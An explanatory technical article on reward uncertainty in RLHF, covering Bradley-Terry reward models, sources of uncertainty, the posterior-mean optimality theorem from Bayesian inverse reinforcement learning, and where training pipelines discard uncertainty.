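# Reducing reward uncertainty to a single score in AI training: what is lost and how to keep it

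## How a reward is learned, and what it can be uncertain about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly large language models, on people's judgments of what those systems produce. All reinforcement learning needs a reward, which is a number measuring how good a response or action is. Training tries to raise this number. The rules of chess determine the reward for a game, but there are no such rules for scoring how helpful an answer about a tax return is, so developers estimate the reward from people's judgments of other answers. Those judgments are few compared with everything a user might ask, often inconsistent, and sometimes in conflict. The evidence therefore supports a range of rewards for each response, some more plausible than others. Most training pipelines keep only one score per response from that range, and the system learns from that score alone.

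What this reduction loses depends on how wide the range is and what made it wide. Both result from how developers learn a reward.

### From comparisons to a trained system

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard pipeline as three stages. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response. Second, the policy writes pairs of responses to many prompts, people mark the response they prefer in each pair, and another network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. Third, developers train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

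People could also give ratings or write critiques, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists both among the alternatives, but comparisons are the usual material. A comparison tells developers which response is better and leaves open by how much. A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, fills the gap. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ is then

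$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two replies to the same prompt, A and B, have rewards of 1.0 and 1.2, the difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that people choose B 55% of the time. A difference of 1 would give 73%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents the formula as a model of human judgment. A person comparing two responses feels a value for each, equal to the true reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the larger felt value. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the sigmoid. Normally distributed errors give the closely related Thurstone model. The reward model therefore depends on an assumption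 about noise, which also sets the unit of reward, so that one additional point multiplies the odds of being chosen by $e$, about 2.7.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters θ until the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, writes the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big),$$

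where $y^+$ is the response people preferred and $y^-$ the one they passed over. A pair in which the model puts the preferred response 3 points ahead adds about 0.05 to the sum. If the model has it 3 points behind, the pair adds about 3.05, and training pushes hard against such errors.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy π to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

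The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The coefficient β sets the price. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the well-known solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

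Let $Z$ be the constant that makes these weights add up to one. Rearranging the objective for a single prompt gives $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the objective is highest exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Because of the exponential, a weak penalty turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Suppose the reference model gives replies A and B equal probability, and B scores 0.2 higher. With β = 1 the trained policy writes B 1.2 times as often as A. With β = 0.1 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.02 it is about 22,000. Real training, with algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), only approximates this optimum, but weakening the penalty has the same kind of effect.

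A reward model can also steer a system without further training. In best-of-n, the policy draws n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the reference, but by a limited amount. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) quotes an upper bound on the KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 for 64 draws. Both training and best-of-n need only one number per response from the reward model.

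### A distribution over whole reward functions

Many reward functions would explain the comparisons about as well as the fitted one. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Yet given 16 candidate responses, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

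Reward uncertainty is the spread of rewards that remain plausible given the available evidence, written as a distribution. The standard way to get one is Bayes' rule, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain for learning systems in general. Start with a prior probability for each candidate function and multiply it by the probability of the observed data under that function. After rescaling, the result is the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after taking the evidence into account:

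$$p(r \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(r)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid r).$$

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) defines the distribution over whole reward functions, so a single draw gives a value for every prompt and response. It is often convenient to look at one response at a time, as Hahami and colleagues do when they replace the score $r(x,y)$ with a random variable $p(r\mid x,y)$, but this leaves out how the rewards of different responses are related. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. If one gives response A 0 and response B 1, and the other gives A 1 and B 2, then each response's reward is uncertain, but B is certainly better by one point. If instead one gives A 0 and B 2, and the other gives both 1, then each response's own distribution is the same as before, but B's lead could be two points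 or zero.

### Where the spread comes from

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data and would shrink with more of it. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, someone who does not know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail may be as unsure as before a coin toss, but can find the answer in a dictionary. The disagreement among the 25 reward models reflects epistemic uncertainty, at least in part. The comparisons were consistent with several reward functions, and chance differences in training determined which one each model learned.

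Label noise is random inconsistency in people's judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they have stored about a user, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs of responses again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59%, not far above chance, where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it gives a rough sense of how much noise there is. If a person picks their usual favourite with the same probability $p$ each time, and we ignore ties, 68% agreement requires $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.68$, which gives $p = 0.8$, so one judgment in five would go against the person's own leaning.

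More data shows more precisely how often people choose each side, but it does not remove the noise from any one judgment. The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse, because a reward model's prediction of a 50% chance for B may rest on thousands of evenly split comparisons or on none at all. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to split the variance of such a prediction into an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, and noise, which is the average variance that remains within each model. The total is 0.25 both for a known toss-up and for complete ignorance, where every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. All of the toss-up's variance is noise, while under complete ignorance about 0.08 is epistemic and about 0.17 is noise. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin that is known to be fair and a coin about which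 nothing is known, since averaging over hypotheses gives a probability of one half for both.

Whether label noise counts as uncertainty about the reward depends on the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model it does not, as *RewardUQ* points out, because the reward is a fixed unknown number and only the choice between responses is random. Other models, such as the one Fang and colleagues use, treat the reward itself as noisy and give each response its own mean and variance. The data do not determine which model to use, so two teams can report quite different "reward uncertainty" from the same comparisons and both be right about the quantity they chose.

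Hidden context is anything that affected a judgment but is not given to the reward model. The term comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which writes the reward as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response given to the model and $z$ is the hidden context. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but for poorer users that information may decide whether they can afford to study. If the reward model's input doesn't identify who was judging, the model must give the information a single value, which standard training sets by a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context can also be the date or the criterion a rater was told to apply, as when developers pool judgments of helpfulness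 with judgments of harmlessness. For an assistant with a memory, it can include what the assistant has stored about the user, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* adds that memory to the reward model's input.

The remaining source of uncertainty is an objective that its designers left ambiguous, as when they ask raters for the more "helpful" response without defining the word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. An ambiguous prompt is a case of hidden context instead, because the user wanted something specific that the prompt doesn't state. With an ambiguous objective, the designers may not have decided what they want, in which case more comparisons can't reveal it.

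### One split vote, two explanations

A real disagreement can test how well these divisions hold up. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses, and found divided preferences in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose four raters split evenly between these responses.

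The split could come from hidden context, if two raters like thorough answers, two like short ones, and the reward model has no record of who was judging. It could equally come from an ambiguous objective, if all four have the same tastes but two took "better" to mean more informative and two took it to mean quicker to use. The votes are the same in either case, and asking everyone again next week would not help because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass any test of consistency. Recording who judged would not help either, since the votes would divide by person under both explanations. Changing the instructions could distinguish the two explanations. If the designers state that brevity counts and the split disappears, the objective was ambiguous. If the split persists, the raters want different things.

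Sorting disagreements by cause is hard even for researchers who read the examples one by one. When three members of the *Diverging Preferences* team independently labelled the causes of 50 disagreements from each dataset, their agreement was about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found that taste in length, format or complexity, together with underspecified prompts, played a part in more than three quarters of the disagreements, which is good evidence against treating every split vote as noise. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read the responses they were judging, calls it a difficult question whether disagreement stems from differing opinions, low confidence or careless work. It found that patterns of reading and re-reading carry some information about which of these is the cause.

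The vocabulary adds to the confusion. Many papers divide all uncertainty into epistemic and "aleatoric", or irreducible randomness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) classifies disagreement among annotators as aleatoric, but then treats it as a sign of ambiguity in the objective, which designers could remove by clarifying the guidelines. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that the two notions are not absolute. Adding a feature to the data can let a model learn what had looked like irreducible randomness, though this takes more data. *JUCAL* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between noise and hidden context is just as unclear. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that their formalism can treat random error in a person's judgment as one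 more unseen variable.

The same data can therefore be divided among the four sources in more than one way. Separating them is still useful because each calls for different work: collecting more comparisons, repeating judgments, recording who judged and under what circumstances, or deciding what the system is for.

Noise averages out only if it has no direction. In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency was systematic. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that shift may come from the remaining raters holding different views, rather than from the reduction in noise. Whatever the cause, a larger sample from the same pool would not have corrected it.

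### Spreads of other kinds

Several other quantities vary in an RLHF pipeline, and it is easy to mistake them for reward uncertainty.

One kind of uncertainty is randomness in outcomes under a known reward. Suppose a coding system earns 1 if its program passes a test and 0 otherwise. The program passes on only 70% of runs because the network sometimes fails. The score varies, but what counts as success is known. Distributional reinforcement learning models this variation, which GX-Chen and colleagues distinguish from their distribution over reward functions.

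Another is the variation of scores across a policy's own responses. Ask a policy the same question three times and one reward model will give the three replies three different scores. Training algorithms use this variation constantly. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) lists several, GRPO among them, that score a group of responses to the same prompt in place of training a separate network to predict the average reward. A table with invented numbers shows the difference:

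| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Reward function 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Reward function 3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Each row shows how one reward function's scores vary across the policy's replies. Reward uncertainty is the variation down a column, which is small for replies 1 and 2 and large for reply 3. A pipeline with a single reward model produces only one row, and sampling more replies from the policy cannot add another.

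The policy can also be uncertain about the right answer. For example, a language model may put 50% on each of two dates for a battle. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys the large literature on measuring this kind of uncertainty and acting on it. The reward can be clear even when the policy is uncertain, since everyone wants the correct date for the battle. A policy can also be certain of every fact in its answer while nobody knows whether the user wanted two sentences or two pages.

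### Scores without a fixed zero

Measuring the spread down a column takes some care, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Add any number $C(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, and the Bradley-Terry probability stays the same:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y) + C(x)] - [r(x,y') + C(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

The constant can differ between prompts because people compare only responses to the same prompt. Two reward models can therefore fit the data equally well even if one gives much higher scores than the other.

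For a single reward model, this is harmless. Best-of-n picks the same winner because every candidate's score shifts by the same amount. The optimal policy also stays the same, because the factor $\exp(C(x)/\beta)$ multiplies every response to the prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Differing zero points cause a problem in an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. If one model gives replies A and B scores of 1.0 and 1.2, and another gives them 11.0 and 11.2, the models make identical predictions about the choice between A and B. But their scores for A differ by ten points, so a naive calculation would show large uncertainty where there is no disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the median or minimum across such models is meaningless. In this example, the minimum would always come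 from the first model, only because its zero point is lower.

To fix this, they add a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to $(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-))^2$, which pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. The second model's scores would shift from 11.0 and 11.2 toward −0.1 and 0.1 without changing its predictions. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook it. Subtracting each model's score for a shared reference response would also work, but the uncertainty would then be about the difference between a response's score and the reference's. Direct ratings of single responses don't have this problem, because the rating scale fixes the zero point.

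A reward model that learns a variance for each response also has an ambiguous scale. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a reward of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 from a reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 2. To fix the scale, they add two yes-or-no labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1, since 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. In the experiments, the extra labels came mostly from other reward models and from language models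 acting as judges, so the reliability of the scale depends on the reliability of those judges.

### Replies A and B

The two replies can be scored on a scale shared by all the reward models, where 0 is the average response to the prompt. Reply A has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Answers like it appear often in the comparisons, and every plausible reward function gives it about the same value. Reply B has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2.

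A pipeline that keeps one score per response passes on only 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B. Best-of-n then always picks B, and a policy trained with β = 0.1 favours B by 7.4 to one. Neither result would change if B's standard deviation were 0.2 or 20.

If the two rewards are independent and normally distributed, the probability that B is the better reply is 54%. B has a 27% chance of being worse than an average response, while A's chance is less than one in a million. There is about a one-in-seven chance that B falls short of A by at least two points, and at a two-point gap people would choose A 88% of the time. Systems whose task depends only on the average reward can ignore these probabilities without loss, but other systems cannot.

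Even together, the mean of 1.2 and the standard deviation of 2 don't show what caused the spread. There may have been too few comparisons involving replies like B, in which case a few hundred more would narrow it. Or half of the people who judged such replies may value them at 3.2 and the other half at −0.8, which gives the same mean and standard deviation even though none of them values the reply at 1.2. More comparisons would then confirm the disagreement without narrowing the spread.

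## When the average reward is all that is needed

If the only aim is the highest average reward, reply B is the right choice and its wide spread makes no difference. The same holds for whole policies, which are compared by their expected return. Return is the total reward from following a policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy that maximizes expected return under an uncertain reward is also optimal for the posterior mean, the single reward function that gives each response its average reward across the posterior. This is the strongest argument for a single score, because under the right conditions the rest of the distribution cannot improve the decision.

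### The theorem and its proof

The result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from people's behaviour instead of from their comparisons. Early methods returned one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information for one answer. In their example, a high reward at any of three places would explain why an expert moves as they do. They therefore computed a posterior, using the assumption that an expert in situation $s$ chooses action $a$ with probability

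$$p(a \mid s, R) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, Q^*(s,a;R)\big).$$

Here $Q^*$ is the return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. With two possible actions, the formula is the Bradley-Terry sigmoid applied to the difference between their returns.

Given the posterior, which policy should an apprentice follow? The answer depends on the fact that return is linear in reward. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of times policy π visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. The return of π under reward function $R$ is

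$$V^\pi(R) = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s).$$

The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, but not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore affects only $R(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^\pi(R)\big] = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)] = V^\pi(\bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the posterior mean. Since the two sides are equal for every policy, the same policy maximizes both. For a language model that answers a prompt once, the visit counts are just the probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$.

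Minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing expected return. Regret is the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible under the true reward. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) explains that the two goals are equivalent because the best possible return does not depend on the policy being chosen.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem more broadly than their proof allows. They claim that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimizes the expected p-norm of the vector of losses from every starting state, for any p. That is true for $p=1$, where the norm is the sum of the losses, but it can fail for $p=2$. Suppose there are two separate choices and two equally plausible reward functions. In the first choice, the option with the higher mean reward loses 0.9 under function 2, and the alternative loses 1 under function 1. In the second choice,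 the functions are swapped. Taking the option with the higher mean both times gives an expected 2-norm of 0.9. Taking it only in the first choice gives 0.67, because both losses then fall under the same function. Ordinary training averages return over starting points, so it is unaffected.

The original proof also covers only finitely many states. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) removed this limit in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They used Fubini's theorem to swap the order of averaging over reward functions and over the policy's trajectories, the sequences of states it passes through. The swap needs bounded returns, which they get from bounded rewards and either discounting or a finite time limit. It also needs the reward function to be independent of the trajectory.

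They then applied the theorem by training a network to predict known rewards from behaviour, minimizing squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the mean, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the output approaches the posterior mean reward. A policy trained on that output does as well as possible given the observed behaviour. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only reached toward the goal and never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred reward, a single number per state, closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, against 90% for policies trained on the true reward. Three methods of imitating the demonstrations made no progress.

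### A robot that makes office supplies

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, but the robot starts by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Suppose the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the robot sees them make one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

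| Robot's output | θ = 1/3 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 2/3 | Average over all θ from 1/3 to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 60 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |

The last column, which uses the full distribution, is identical to the column for θ = 1/2, which uses only the mean, so the robot makes 50 of each either way. This choice is best on average but probably not best for the true θ. Staples alone would be better for any θ below 4/9, and paperclips alone would be better for any θ above 5/9. Together, these ranges contain two thirds of the plausible values.

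The robot can average θ in this example because the reward is linear in θ. In general, it must average the rewards rather than the parameters. Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually gives a different reward function from averaging their scores.

### With a KL penalty

The KL penalty in RLHF does not depend on the reward, so averaging over reward functions leaves it unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\bar R(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

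The optimal policy is the usual one, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\bar R/\beta)$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that training on automatically checked answers uses the same objective as training on human preferences, with a different source of reward, so the result covers both. Correlations between rewards don't affect the optimal policy. For example, the policy is the same whether B is certain to score one point more than A or is equally likely to score two points more or the same, because B's mean lead is one point in both cases.

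The reward has to be averaged before taking the exponential. Suppose A is worth exactly 1.0, B is worth 3.2 or −0.8 with equal probability, and β = 1. B's mean reward is 1.2, so if the reference model writes A and B equally often, the optimal policy writes B 55% of the time. Hahami and colleagues derive a different rule by treating $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averaging that probability over the possible rewards. The resulting score is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, which is never below the mean. For B it is 2.5, and the policy would write B 82% of the time. Both rules produce one number per response, but the second favours uncertain responses, so it no longer maximizes the expected value of the RLHF objective.

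### What the argument assumes

Maximizing an average makes sense only for someone indifferent to risk, who would accept a possible loss of two points for an equally likely gain of two. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot whose designer wrote a reward for grass, dirt and a target without thinking of lava. The designer's tests contained no lava, so they gave no evidence of whether lava was harmless or terrible. The researchers wrote that planning with the mean "will ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". They instead had the robot plan for the worst of several plausible reward functions, and it mostly avoided lava.

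The average reward is enough if the reward measures how much each outcome matters, because a disaster would then already count as very bad and there would be no reason for extra caution. But Bradley-Terry rewards measure how reliably people choose one response over another. If 95% of people prefer a harmless answer to a dangerous one, the reward gap is about 3 points, the same as if 95% preferred a clear answer to a clumsy one. An average of such scores does not reflect how much worse a dangerous answer is than a clumsy one.

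The theorem also assumes that the system will learn nothing more about the reward before it acts, because the proof needs the reward function and the trajectory to be independent. If the office-supplies robot can ask about θ, its later actions depend on the answer, and therefore on the true reward. A robot that learned θ exactly before choosing would earn 53.3 on average instead of 50, but a robot that uses only the mean has no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and Dragan's team prove that the mean suffices only in the final phase, when the robot acts alone. While the robot can still learn, the best behaviour may depend on its whole belief about θ.

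The posterior must also be correct, in which case heavy selection does no harm. If B's posterior mean is 1.2, its expected reward is 1.2 whether it was the only candidate or the winner among 10,000, because the search adds no evidence about B's true reward. When the posterior is wrong, optimization favours the responses it overrates. Schwarzer's team saw this when their labelled examples left out regions that a policy could reach. The network sometimes inferred a reward with false peaks in those regions, which the policy could exploit.

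The reward functions being averaged must share a unit. Suppose two functions are equally plausible. One gives response A a reward of 1 and B 0, and the other gives A 0 and B 0.5. The means are 0.5 and 0.25, so A wins. Multiplying the second function by 10 changes the means to 0.5 and 2.5, so B wins, although each function still ranks the responses as before. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) normalizes every sampled function to the same total weight, because rescaling a reward leaves its optimal policy unchanged. This makes the functions comparable by convention but doesn't show that the convention is right. The noise in people's choices sets the unit in a Bradley-Terry model, so a reward model trained on consistent raters will have larger gaps between responses than one trained on careless raters with the same tastes,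 and it will count for more in the average.

Reward functions don't need a shared zero point when responses are compared by their mean reward, because adding a constant to any one function shifts the mean reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. They do need one for rules that use the worst case, as *Inverse Reward Design* also shows.

Finally, the environment has to stay the same, or someone has to redo the calculation, because the proof holds for each environment separately. If the environment changes but the evidence about the reward does not, the mean reward function is still the right one to maximize, but the policy may need retraining. New evidence changes the mean itself. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) uses mazes with three goals, where an expert always walks to the nearest one. Watching the expert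 repeatedly in the same maze would never reveal the other two, so the method picks new mazes in which the expert's path will be informative and updates the posterior after each.

Updating a reward estimate requires its old uncertainty as well as its old mean. Suppose a response has a mean reward of 1.2, and a new measurement gives 0, with a standard error of 1. The mean falls to 1.15 if the old standard deviation was 0.2, but to 0.24 if it was 2. Developers who stored only the 1.2 cannot tell which updated mean is correct.

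### Can the mean contradict the demonstrations?

Choi and Kim (2011) object in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the posterior mean averages over all reward functions, including infinitely many that conflict with what the demonstrator did, which can produce a policy that no demonstration supports. Their example has five states in a row, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. One action moves right with probability 60% and left otherwise, and the other jumps to the left end. The demonstrator always tries to move right, but the policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end once it is there. The policy for the most probable reward function matches the demonstrator in every state.

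The example is weaker evidence against the mean than it looks. Choi and Kim use normal priors centred on the true rewards, with a standard deviation of 1, and describe the prior mean as equal to the truth. But they also restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which cuts off part of each bell curve and moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54. The most probable values stay at the true 0.1 and 1. With rewards of 0.47 and 0.54, staying at the left end is the better policy, so even before any data, the prior mean led to the wrong policy and the most probable reward led to the right one. The prior does not explain everything, though. With a uniform prior, which does not have this bias toward the truth, the mean did even worse and the most probable reward still matched the demonstrator.

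The posterior mean is for making decisions, and a good decision need not reproduce what the demonstrator did. Under the model, demonstrators can make mistakes. If another action is better on average, given the prior and the possibility of error, a system meant to maximise expected return should take it. Someone who instead wants to explain the demonstrator's behaviour may reasonably prefer a reward function that fits every action the demonstrator took.

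Anyone certain that the demonstrator never errs can build that into the model by giving zero probability to every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is not optimal. That policy is then optimal for the mean reward too. Choi and Kim show that the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal are exactly those satisfying a set of linear inequalities, and an average of functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them.

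Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on grids of up to 1,024 squares. With the true prior, policies for the most probable reward did better than policies for the mean at all four problem sizes where both methods ran, with losses of 0.16, 0.45, 0.41 and 0.77 against 2.21, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.90. If the posterior were exact and correct, policies for the mean would do at least as well on average over many such problems. In these tests, however, the demonstrators acted optimally but were modeled as sometimes making mistakes, the mean was estimated from a finite number of random samples, and each figure averaged only ten sets of demonstrations. The results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they are a reason for caution with approximate posteriors.

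### Three ways to choose one reward function

The theorem supports the posterior mean, and other estimates can lead to other decisions. A maximum-likelihood fit is the reward function that makes the observed data most probable. The most probable reward function, also called the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, takes the prior into account as well. Suppose a developer must choose among a short, a medium and a long answer, and users want either brevity or detail:

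| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if users want brevity | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Reward if users want detail | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Posterior mean | 6 | 7 | 4 |

The prior probability of brevity is 75%, but the data are twice as probable if users want detail. Bayes' rule then gives 60% for brevity and 40% for detail. The maximum-likelihood fit is the detail function, which ranks the long answer highest. The most probable function is brevity, which ranks the short answer highest. The mean is highest for the medium answer, which therefore has the highest expected reward, although neither function ranks it first.

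A standard reward model is a maximum-likelihood fit, because training minimizes the negative log-probability of people's choices. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) describes maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as fitting its parameters the same way. Penalties that keep a model's parameters small act as a prior and turn the fit into a MAP estimate. Choi and Kim recast five earlier methods as MAP estimation, four of them with a uniform prior, under which the most probable reward function is the one that fits best. The theorem does not directly justify using any of these scores. With plenty of data, the maximum-likelihood, MAP and average estimates are usually close, but they can differ widely for replies unlike anything in the comparisons.

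Replies A and B show how much this can matter. Suppose 1.0 and 1.2 are raw estimates with standard errors of 0.2 and 2, and not posterior means as before. Suppose also that, before seeing the data, the developer expects rewards to be normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation τ = 1. The posterior mean is then the raw estimate multiplied by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where σ is the standard error. A's score becomes 0.96 and B's becomes 0.24, so even a system indifferent to risk should choose A. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) uses the same factor in a KL-penalized objective, applying it to estimates of how much better an action is than the policy's average. The system still receives one number per action, but computing that number requires the uncertainty.

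Calculating a posterior mean can take a lot of compute. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by drawing many reward functions from the posterior, and they have to work out the optimal behaviour for each one to check how well it explains the demonstrations. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with deep networks this can take hours per function, and the method needs thousands of functions. The regression that Schwarzer's team used avoids these calculations, but it needs examples with known rewards, and developers use RLHF because they don't have those.

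## Where training pipelines discard uncertainty, and why

The standard pipeline produces one score per response by dropping information at several points, from when a person compares two answers to just before the policy is updated. It does not compute a posterior mean. Some of the dropped information cannot be recovered because nobody recorded it, but developers could still compute the rest from data and models they have kept.

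### What the label leaves out

A rater who finds one answer to a tax question slightly better than another might put the probability that it is better at 51%. Another rater, judging a different pair, might say 99%. The usual dataset records only the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one for each judgment, so this difference in confidence is lost. Hahami and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry loss turns both 0.51 and 0.99 into the same hard label, which worsens the reward model's calibration, the agreement between its predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

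Let $d$ be the chosen answer's lead in reward. With a hard label, the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, which keeps falling as $d$ grows, so the pair on its own pushes the lead up without limit. If the dataset had recorded the rater's probability $p$, developers could minimize

$$-p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

instead. This is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, at a lead of 0.04 for the first rater and 4.6 for the second.

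Judgments of similar pairs can together recover part of the lost information. If raters prefer one kind of answer 51% of the time, the reward model will learn to score it slightly higher. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on ordinary binary labels to output a mean and a standard deviation, and reversed a growing share of those labels. The model's uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed, then fell. A large set of binary labels therefore contains information about inconsistency, but it can't show how sure a particular rater was about a particular pair. Asking the rater again would produce a new judgment, which may differ from the first.

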